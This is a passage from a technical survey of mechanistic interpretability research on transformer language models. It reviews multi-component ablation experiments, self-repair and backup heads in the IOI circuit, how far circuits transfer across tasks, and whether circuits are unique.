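Experiments are needed to determine how large the interactions are on complex tasks. Applying the curvature bound requires knowing how far such a task moves each component and how curved the later layers are over that distance. Longer tasks may involve more components and larger changes, which would allow larger interactions. But a model might also keep its subtasks in separate directions of the residual stream, as most of the compiled programs do, and then their effects would add up no matter how many subtasks there were. Both possibilities are consistent with all of these theorems, and the measurements so far come from short completions and artificial programs.

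## Experiments that disable several components at once

Several research groups have ablated components together and compared the joint loss with the sum of the losses from ablating each component separately. Unless stated otherwise, "interaction" below means the joint loss minus that sum.

### Self-repair

After Wang and colleagues found backup heads in the IOI circuit, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. They gave it facts to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The first was the layer's direct effect, or how much its own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The second was the drop in that logit after resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with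 its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be larger, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also break later layers.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer, later layers partly compensated for it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the answer's score, also lowered it less. The direct effects of the other attention layers hardly changed, which suggests that most pairs of attention layers interact only weakly. But these experiments ablated one layer at a time on a few examples, and a layer can keep the same direct effect while passing different information to later layers.

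Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ran similar tests on single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens of training data for the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but resample ablation of the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, they found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. The repair was usually partial, and it varied too much for any fixed correction to work. For the same head, the rest of the model compensated for almost none of the lost effect on some tokens and more than all of it on others.

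Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. Its effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the rescaling amplified the remaining signal on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

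Self-repair describes the response to one ablation. To see what it implies for two, suppose that all of the missing 0.3 comes from a single later component, B. B could, for example, be a backup that starts contributing more or a suppressor that stops counteracting the head. The numbers for B are invented.

| | B is a backup | B is a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the head | 0.5 | 0.5 |
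| Direct effect of B, head intact | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Direct effect of B, head ablated | 0.4 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating the head | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss from ablating B | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Loss from ablating both | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Interaction | +0.3 | +0.3 |

In both cases the interaction is positive and equals the self-repair. A positive interaction therefore doesn't show that one component can perform the other's function. The losses from ablating each component alone help to tell the two cases apart, because ablating a suppressor improves the answer.

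### Name movers and their backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the losses in the IOI circuit are from additive, using zero ablation in GPT-2 small on prompts where the logit difference averaged 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Joint loss minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
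| All 11 heads | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Within each group, the losses are nearly additive, and the large discrepancy appears only when both groups are disabled. Treating each group as a single part gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, more than half of the joint loss. Gong and colleagues report that a random set of the same size was roughly additive, but they give no figure. This comparison is weak because most heads have little effect on the task, and small effects leave little room for a discrepancy.

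They also measured each group of heads' direct contribution to the output. Ablating the name movers removed a contribution of 2.52. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, so the backups account for only about half of the compensation by attention heads. The other 133 heads include the negative name movers, so some of the rest may come from suppression that stopped.

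Partly suppressing the name movers was enough to produce the response. With the name movers intact, ablating one backup reduced performance by 0.047 on average. The reduction grew to 0.076 when Gong and colleagues halved the name movers' outputs and to 0.104 when they set those outputs to zero. So the interaction isn't just an artefact of the unusual state that a full ablation creates.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for backups that researchers don't already know about. A researcher supplies a set $S$ of important heads, and the method scores every other head $u$ by how much its effect grows once $S$ is gone:

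$$\mathrm{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the change in all the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, $\delta_{u \mid S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ when $S$ is already ablated, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The difference $\delta_{u \mid S} - \delta_u$ is exactly the sum of all interactions between $u$ and the heads in $S$, including those among three or more heads. With three name movers and 141 other heads, this takes 283 ablation runs. The method doesn't separate the individual interactions, and positive and negative ones can cancel.

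The standard measure of such a ranking is the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead disabled other sets of three heads that did about as much damage as the name movers, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. A version that used only pair interactions scored 0.927, which suggests that terms for three or more heads add little to the ranking in this circuit. Even so, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups.

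Some of the undocumented heads may be real backups. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze other heads at their normal outputs to stop them from responding to the ablation. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, while freezing the method's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90. In a completeness test with the name movers ablated, the circuit's loss differed from the full model's by 0.47 without any backups. The gap was 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 with the method's top eight heads added.

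The evidence from other mechanisms and models is weaker. Across four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head actually contributed to repair. In eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method was used to select ten heads to ablate alongside the four main induction heads. Ablating these ten did more damage than ablating ten random heads in every model, but in three models, ranking heads by ordinary single ablations produced a more damaging set. These tests compared sets of heads, so they don't show how large the interactions are in those models.

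### The larger interaction with the negative name movers

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ablated the same name movers and backups in GPT-2 small, together with the two negative name movers. The experiment used four wordings of the IOI prompt, each with the names in both orders, and 128 pairs of names. The table gives the interactions in logits. The last row is the loss for the three groups together, minus their separate losses and all three pair interactions.

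| Groups ablated together | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | +1.08 | +1.27 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | +1.83 | +1.68 |
| Backups and negative name movers | +0.50 | +0.52 |
| All three, beyond the pairs | +0.32 | +0.60 |

All of these interactions are positive, and the three pairs ranked in the same order for every wording and both types of ablation. The sizes of the interactions are less stable. For name movers and backups, zero ablation gave +1.27 here and +0.72 in Gong and colleagues' experiment, which used a different set of prompts.

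The largest interaction is between the name movers and the negative name movers, and it doesn't involve backup. Under mean ablation, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.30, while removing the negative name movers raised it by 2.27. If the effects were additive, removing both groups would raise it by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. As in the suppressor case from the invented example, the negative name movers have much less to suppress once the name movers are gone, so removing them raises the logit difference much less.

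These three groups work in parallel at the end of the circuit. When one group feeds into another, their interaction can have the opposite sign, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed into them. The sign therefore depends partly on which stages of a circuit a researcher ablates.

An additive prediction can also be wrong about which name is ahead. On one wording, Erramilli found that ablating the name movers reduced the right name's lead by 0.463 logits, ablating the backups reduced it by 0.350, and ablating both reduced it by 1.869. Suppose the right name initially leads by 1.5 logits. Adding the separate losses predicts that it will still lead by 0.69 after both ablations, but with the measured joint loss it trails by 0.37. If it initially leads by 3 logits, both calculations leave it ahead.

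### Evidence that adding often suffices

To test less extreme cases than removing two whole groups, Erramilli ablated 239 combinations of these 13 heads, using mean ablation and one wording of the prompt. An additive model, fitted to some combinations and tested on others, explained 75% of the variance in the losses. Adding an interaction term for each pair of groups raised this to 91% and cut the average error from 0.386 to 0.236 logits. Most of the gain came from the interaction between name movers and negative name movers, which alone raised the explained variance to 89%. The interaction between name movers and backups raised it only to 77%. That interaction was large when both groups were completely removed, but few of the combinations came close to that.

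Effects in one circuit can be 75% additive even when a joint loss is nearly twice the sum of the separate losses, because the two comparisons use different additive predictions. Gong and colleagues added up losses measured in the intact model, where the backups do little. Erramilli fitted an additive model across many damaged versions of the circuit, so the fit could give the backups more weight. How well that model fits also depends on the mix of combinations, which deliberately included many with at least two name movers missing. The comparison by Gong and colleagues is the relevant one for a researcher who has only single ablations.

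Some measurements in larger models are much closer to additive. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) studied what determines whether chat models refuse a harmful request. They measured the average logit of words that begin a refusal ("Sorry") minus the average logit of words that begin a compliant answer ("Sure"). In each of four models, they selected the 15 MLP neurons that seemed most important and ablated all 105 pairs by setting the neurons' output weights to zero. They divided the size of each interaction, ignoring its sign, by the size of the joint effect, so these results can't show whether the joint effects were above or below the sum of the individual effects.

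In Qwen3-4B, the interaction averaged 2% of the joint effect for pairs in which at least one neuron had a clearly measurable effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 6% for neurons in the same layer and 26% for neurons in different layers. The 26% is similar to the one-fifth found for two MLP blocks in the Greater-Than task. In the other two models, the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise, so the test was inconclusive.

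Neurons in the same MLP block all receive the same input, so ablating one can't change the activation of another. They can interact only through later computation, such as the final rescaling. Ablating a neuron in an earlier layer, however, can change the input to a neuron in a later one, which explains the difference between layers. Pairs from a single layer are therefore an easy case for additivity, but the steps of a complex task are likely to be spread over many layers.

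Liu and colleagues also tested whether pair interactions explained the errors of an additive model. They measured 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B on 16 prompts. For each prompt, they summed the signed interactions and compared the total with the additive model's error. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18. They concluded that the interactions were mostly noise that did not accumulate in a consistent direction, and that the additive ranking was a good first approximation.

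That conclusion is reasonable for ranking neurons, but the low correlations don't show that the additive model was accurate. Its unexplained errors could come from interactions among three or more neurons or from pairs that Liu and colleagues didn't measure. With only 16 prompts, the correlations are also very imprecise.

Erramilli found that an additive model fit better in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment pushed the residual stream along chosen directions in up to eight layers at once, rather than ablating components, and measured the model's preference for refusing. An additive model explained 98% of the variance for new combinations of pushes, and adding terms for all 28 pairwise interactions made no detectable difference. A larger model can therefore respond almost additively to changes in several layers. But these changes were along broad directions that separate harmful prompts from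 harmless ones, and the same might not hold for removing particular heads.

### The single-cell model and the word "redundancy"

The most one-sided result comes from Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells rather than on language. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions drawn from a large set. Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the sets, all three features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov then set every combination of features within each set to zero and measured the effects on features in layer 17, using 200 cells for each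 combination.

Across 5,000 such effects, the joint effect was below the sum in 94.1% of cases, about equal to it in 5.8% and above it in 0.14%. For the seven sets about a single process, the joint effect of all three features averaged 59% of the sum. For pairs, it averaged 74%.

Kendiukhov calls a joint effect "redundancy" when it is smaller than the sum of the separate effects and "synergy" when it is larger. This conflicts with the ordinary sense of "redundant", in which either of two components can do the job. The name movers and their backups are redundant in that sense, so disabling both groups does more damage than the sum of disabling each alone. In Geneformer, the joint effect is smaller than the sum because the first ablation has already done much of the damage that the second would do.

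When an AND gate needs several features at once, disabling them together causes a smaller loss than the sum of the losses from disabling each one alone. The same is true of a chain in which each feature feeds the next. Kendiukhov infers from the near absence of "synergy" that the model has no AND gates, but either structure would produce the pattern Kendiukhov found. The experiment does provide evidence against backups among these features, since backups would push the joint loss above the sum.

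The calculation is also biased towards results below the sum, because it uses the absolute size of each effect. Suppose two features each raise a later feature by 0.5 and a third lowers it by 0.4. If the effects add perfectly, the joint effect is 0.6. The absolute sizes sum to 1.4, so the calculation gives a ratio of 43% and counts this additive case as below the sum. It is unclear how many of the 4,703 cases below the sum arose this way.

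The fall from 74% for pairs to 59% for three features also doesn't show that a new kind of dependence appears with three features. If each feature had an effect of 1 and each pair had a joint effect of 1.48, each pair interaction would be −0.52. With no further interaction, the joint effect of all three would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, or 48% of the sum of their separate effects. The measured 59% is higher, so under these assumptions the pair interactions alone would more than explain the shortfall.

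### From components to subtasks

Nearly all of these experiments concern components within one small task. The name movers, their backups and the negative name movers all act on the final copying step of the IOI task. Strong interactions among them are compatible with explaining subtasks separately, because these heads all belong to the same subtask. The closest evidence on interactions between subtasks is the negative interaction between the induction and S-inhibition heads. It is also large, but those heads perform neighbouring steps in the same short task.

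The choice of components also makes it hard to say how common large interactions are. Gong et al. and Erramilli studied heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups or suppressors, so large interactions were likely. Liu et al. used a score that assumes additivity to select neurons, and their clearest results come from neurons with large individual effects. A perfect backup has no individual effect in the intact model, so this kind of selection would miss it.

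Whether an interaction appears can depend on the choice of units. Erramilli examined compiled programs that detect the letter A followed by the letter B. When the units were "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive model explained only about half of the variance in the detector's output, and a model that also included the product of the two units explained all of it. When the units included the detector itself, an additive model was enough, although the computation was the same. Similarly, treating a whole subtask as one unit could hide the interactions inside it, which would be useful if the interactions between subtasks were small.

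None of these experiments measures those remaining interactions on a complex task. Measuring them in the baker's problem would mean disabling the components that select the numbers, then those that choose subtraction, then both sets together, and comparing the losses. A researcher would first need to know that the model uses the circuits found for each subtask on its own when it solves the full problem.

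## Experiments that test a circuit on a different task

Researchers can combine circuits found on separate datasets only if each circuit explains the model on prompts beyond those used to find it. The first experiments to test this gave encouraging results.

### Early evidence of reuse

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the circuits for IOI and a task called Colored Objects. A typical Colored Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then asks what colour the pencil is. They used GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small, and first confirmed that the two models have much the same IOI circuit. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits in GPT-2 Medium contained 32 attention heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) were in both.

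Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. In Colored Objects, the repeated word is "pencil", and three "content gatherer" heads use it to direct the movers' attention to the right colour. These three heads are only in the Colored Objects circuit, while three inhibition heads and a negative name mover are only in the IOI circuit.

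On Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium always output one of the three listed colours, but it was the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads would help if they received a better signal, so they forced these heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

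This is better evidence of reuse than a count of shared heads, because a prediction from one task's circuit held on another task. But the researchers supplied the heads with information about which colours were wrong, and working that out is most of the problem. The experiment shows how the movers respond to an inhibition signal that GPT-2 Medium did not produce reliably by itself.

The same experiment gives a rough check of whether the effects of the two interventions add up. Intervening only on the inhibition heads raised accuracy by 31.9 points, and intervening only on the negative name mover raised it by 28.5. These gains sum to 60.4 points, but intervening on both raised accuracy by 44.1. Accuracy could have risen by at most 50.4 points, so this ceiling accounts for at least 10 points of the 16-point shortfall.

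*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, tests whether the IOI circuit holds across model sizes and over 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia family of models. Individual heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. The algorithm stayed the same, with repetition detection followed by inhibition and then copying, and it was similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Finding different heads in a circuit therefore doesn't show that the algorithm has changed.

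*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) described a way to translate a circuit from a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. The translated circuits were usually about as faithful as circuits found directly in the larger model. A translation learned on one task often worked on others, and it didn't always work best on its own task. The translation therefore probably carries over some general information about which components matter.

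### Overlap, transfer and specificity

Suppose researchers have found one circuit for task A and another for task B. If they say that the two tasks share a circuit, they may mean any of three things.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Overlap: the circuits contain the same parts | Divide the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either (the Jaccard similarity) |
| Transfer: A's circuit also explains the model on B | Ablate everything outside A's circuit and measure its faithfulness on B |
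| Specificity: A's circuit matters more for A than for other tasks | Ablate A's circuit and compare the damage to A with the damage to other tasks |

None of these claims implies another. If the circuits for A and B each have 100 connections and share 90, their Jaccard similarity is 90/110, or 0.82, but A's circuit will still fail on B if one of the ten connections it lacks feeds an AND gate that B needs. Two circuits with no connections in common can both work on B if each supplies one input of an OR gate. A circuit might also transfer to many tasks because it consists of components that every task needs, in which case ablating it damages all of them.

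For this reason, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures overlap and transfer separately. It also divides the faithfulness of a borrowed circuit by that of the task's own circuit. A faithfulness of 0.6 for the borrowed circuit is poor if the task's own circuit reaches 0.95, but as good as one could expect if that circuit reaches only 0.6.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

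High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. The clearest example is a circuit that Rai and colleagues found on an equal mix of arithmetic and entity binding. It was at least as faithful to each task as the circuit found on that task alone, although neither single-task circuit explained the other task.

The make-up of the mixed circuit explains this result. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both tasks' own circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search method can return only one circuit. It scores each connection on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the top 5%. A connection that matters a lot on half the prompts still gets a high average. The faithfulness test then succeeds because the kept connections include those needed for each prompt.

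Rai and colleagues then asked whether the same thing happens when nobody mixes tasks on purpose. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and sequence completion, in which the model continues a sequence it has already seen. The variants differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or subject matter (names or single letters). In three models, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a failure when the circuit was less faithful on the second variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

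| Task | Pairs where both circuits transfer | Pairs where only one transfers | Pairs where neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of the 136 pairs. One-way transfer was the most common result, and it can happen when one variant requires everything the other does and more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, a circuit from a group of three-number additions also worked for two numbers, but a circuit from two-number additions didn't work for three. If this were typical, explanations of simple versions of a task would tend to fail on harder versions.

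Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant, but 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth object. Other failures may have been small, because any shortfall larger than the noise counted as a failure. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Both circuits transferred in 15 of the 35 pairs from the other three tasks.

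Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transferred, 0.55 for pairs where only one did, and 0.45 for the seven pairs where neither did.

Rai and colleagues propose to remedy this by grouping the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they list the connections that account for 99% of the total importance. They compress each list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar lists. They then run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

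This worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every group contained examples of only one task. It also worked fairly well on the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred. At least 87% of the examples in these pairs fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The resulting circuits clearly explained different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two pairs when the groups were random. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many variants to look for, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

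Grouping examples helps when different examples use different mechanisms, but in a complex task a single example can use several. Every version of the baker's problem requires the model to select numbers and to subtract, so sorting the problems into groups cannot separate selection from subtraction.

### The trade-off between consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani asked whether a task's circuit recurs from one prompt to the next, and whether it matters more for that task than for others. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they found a circuit made up of the most important 10% of the model's parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

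| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. A second method for scoring importance gave the same contrast, with a specificity gap of 5.4 points for circuits of heads and MLP blocks and 26.8 points for neuron circuits. Li and Subramani also tested circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, but only in Gemma-2-2B. These were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

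Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and two attended to relevant words regardless of the task. The addition circuit was more task-specific than the others. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that distinguished the addition circuit from another task's, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

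These results weaken the argument that two tasks use the same algorithm because they use the same components. Merullo and colleagues' evidence is less affected, and much more convincing than a 78% overlap alone would be, because they compared only attention heads, identified what the heads did and tested a prediction about them.

Overlap also depends heavily on the search method. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. With the first method alone, the circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Researchers therefore learn very little by comparing circuits from two papers that used different methods.

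The trade-off makes it hard to study a task with several subtasks. To measure the interaction between selection and subtraction, a researcher has to disable each one separately. Ablating a circuit of heads and MLP blocks might disable both at once. Ablating neurons would be more selective, but the researcher might need a different set of neurons for each problem.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that a circuit in Qwen3-0.6B can also transfer to new prompts without containing any information about them. The model chose between two cities when asked for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the selected neurons were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same neurons reduced the lead by 24% on ten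 new questions.

When Yavuz replaced the activations of this group of neurons with their values from other capital questions, the answer's lead didn't change. The neurons had almost the same activation whatever the question was. The model depends on that constant signal, but there was no sign that it carries information about which city is right. By the usual standards, the group still looks like part of a circuit for recalling capitals. Additive effects and successful transfer are easy to obtain from neurons like these, so neither result shows that researchers have explained how the model produces the answer.

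### Many circuits for one task

Even for a single task on a single dataset, there may be no unique circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny network in which two parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy a binary input $X$ and feed an OR gate. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie, because $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are the same size. Researchers can tell the three circuits apart by intervening on one part at a time. If $X$ is 0 and a researcher forces $B$ to be 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit $\{A\}$ outputs 0. Forcing $A$ to be 1 rules out $\{B\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A, B\}$.

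Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternatives of this kind in GPT-2. After finding one IOI circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for using the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. With all connections outside it set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of accurate circuits had similarities between 5.1% and 11.0%. Across 20 searches on IOI, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

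Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these circuits differ from backup heads because all of them are active during normal operation, not only when another component fails. Their tests support the weaker conclusion that a circuit can do the task alone when all the other connections are set to zero. This doesn't show how much the intact model relies on that circuit.

One of their examples shows how large the difference may be. Starting from the 11 shared connections, they found a circuit of only three that ranked the right name above the wrong one 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. In the intact model, this head is a negative name mover, which lowers the right name's score. With only these connections, the head receives the words to act on but no information about where to attend, so it may attend equally to every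 word and lower each name's score once per mention. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher score. If this explanation is right, the three connections solve IOI by a shortcut rather than by the full model's method.

The three connections also interact strongly. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The effects of single removals therefore barely predicted the effect of removing two together. Some of this interaction may come from measuring accuracy instead of logits.

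When Chen, Jin and colleagues banned all three connections from the search, they couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole dataset. But they found accurate circuits after splitting the prompts by the order of the names, with "When Mary and John" in one group and "When John and Mary" in the other. The three connections seemed indispensable partly because the researchers had treated IOI as one task. Rai and colleagues found the same difficulty with other variants.

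The number of acceptable circuits also depends on the test, and stricter tests reduce it. These circuits only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Using another search method, Chen, Jin and colleagues compared this requirement with a stricter one, under which a circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter requirement raised the lowest overlap between circuits from two runs from 6% to 34%, though the circuits still differed considerably.

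Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a simple copying task and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits looked specialised, with larger ones for rare words, but connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

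Makou and colleagues' explanation is that when several connections could do the same job, small differences in the data decide which ones the search keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that the models used different components for the two tasks, and the circuit tests also detected this difference.

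The way researchers evaluate circuits can hide such differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different reasonable choices of analysis produced different circuits, and that these circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who find two different circuits therefore have to test each one on the data used to find the other before deciding whether they have found two mechanisms or two samples of the same mechanism.

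Yavuz found a similar lack of uniqueness among single neurons. In three small language models, patching a group of 12 neurons often made the model answer a two-step question, such as one about *The Lion King*, with the intermediate answer instead of the final one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. An additive model still explained 84% to 90% of the variance in the subsets' effects, depending on the language model. Effects can be mostly additive even when no particular neuron is necessary, because many different combinations of neurons have a total effect large enough to change the answer.

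### Shared representations and shared circuits

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) report some evidence of reuse in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to write sentences of a fixed length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". They then replaced the residual stream at the token after the number with activations from a prompt that asked for a different length. The model ended its sentence at the other length, but only when they patched between about layer 4 and layer 18. Three heads in layer 18 read from that token. One had its largest output early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end, so their combined output tracked how much of the sentence was left.

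The model also uses lengths that are only implicit in the prompt. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would have the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with activations from strings of another length, and the predicted length of the third changed to match. They then searched ordinary text for places where the layer 18 attention output resembled the countdown signal, and found them near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, file hashes and table cells.

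The patching experiments show where the model stores length information in two tasks. The evidence for the other tasks is weaker, because finding a similar activation doesn't show that the model depends on it. Still, a countdown is plausibly a subtask that researchers could explain once and then recognise in many larger tasks.

Tasks with similar representations don't necessarily share a circuit. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied tasks that involve moving around a cycle, such as finding the day two days after Wednesday. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seven such tasks had circular representations, with weekdays, months or clock positions arranged in order around a circle. But the circuits they found, made up of MLP neurons in one layer, overlapped little, with a median Jaccard similarity of 0.122.

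They then tested whether one task could use another's computation. For example, while the model solved a problem about months, they would zero the neurons in the weekday circuit and then fill them with activations from a weekday problem. Activations from a problem with the same operation, such as moving two steps forward, restored much more of the lost performance than activations from a problem with a different operation. A circular arrangement of the concepts was not enough, and the operation also had to match. The difference in recovery between matching and non-matching operations averaged 0.651, on a scale where 1 means full recovery.

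This result doesn't show that the tasks use separate mechanisms. The researchers could measure recovery only when zeroing the weekday neurons had damaged the month task, so the month task was using some neurons outside its own circuit. The low overlap between the circuits therefore understates how much the tasks share. The circuits were also imperfect, since only three of the seven reached the researchers' threshold of 80% of the layer's contribution on new prompts. Desai and Pendharkar cite a contrasting result by Feucht and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in one layer perform addition for several cyclic tasks.

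### Circuit stability

Pairwise comparisons become unwieldy when a task has many subtasks. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a single measure of whether a model handles all of them in the same way. Instead of deciding which connections are in the circuit, Sun gives every connection a score. For a subtask $s$, the score of connection $e$ is

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim s}\left[L(M_{-e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

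Here $M$ is the model, $M_{-e}$ is the model with $e$ ablated, $y$ is the correct answer to prompt $x$, and $L$ measures performance. The score is therefore the average effect of ablating that connection alone. Sun compares two subtasks by the rank correlation $\rho$ between their scores. A model is stable on a task if

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

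where $S$ is a way of dividing the task into subtasks and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen threshold. The average similarity between two randomly drawn subtasks has to exceed the threshold for every division that the researcher considers.

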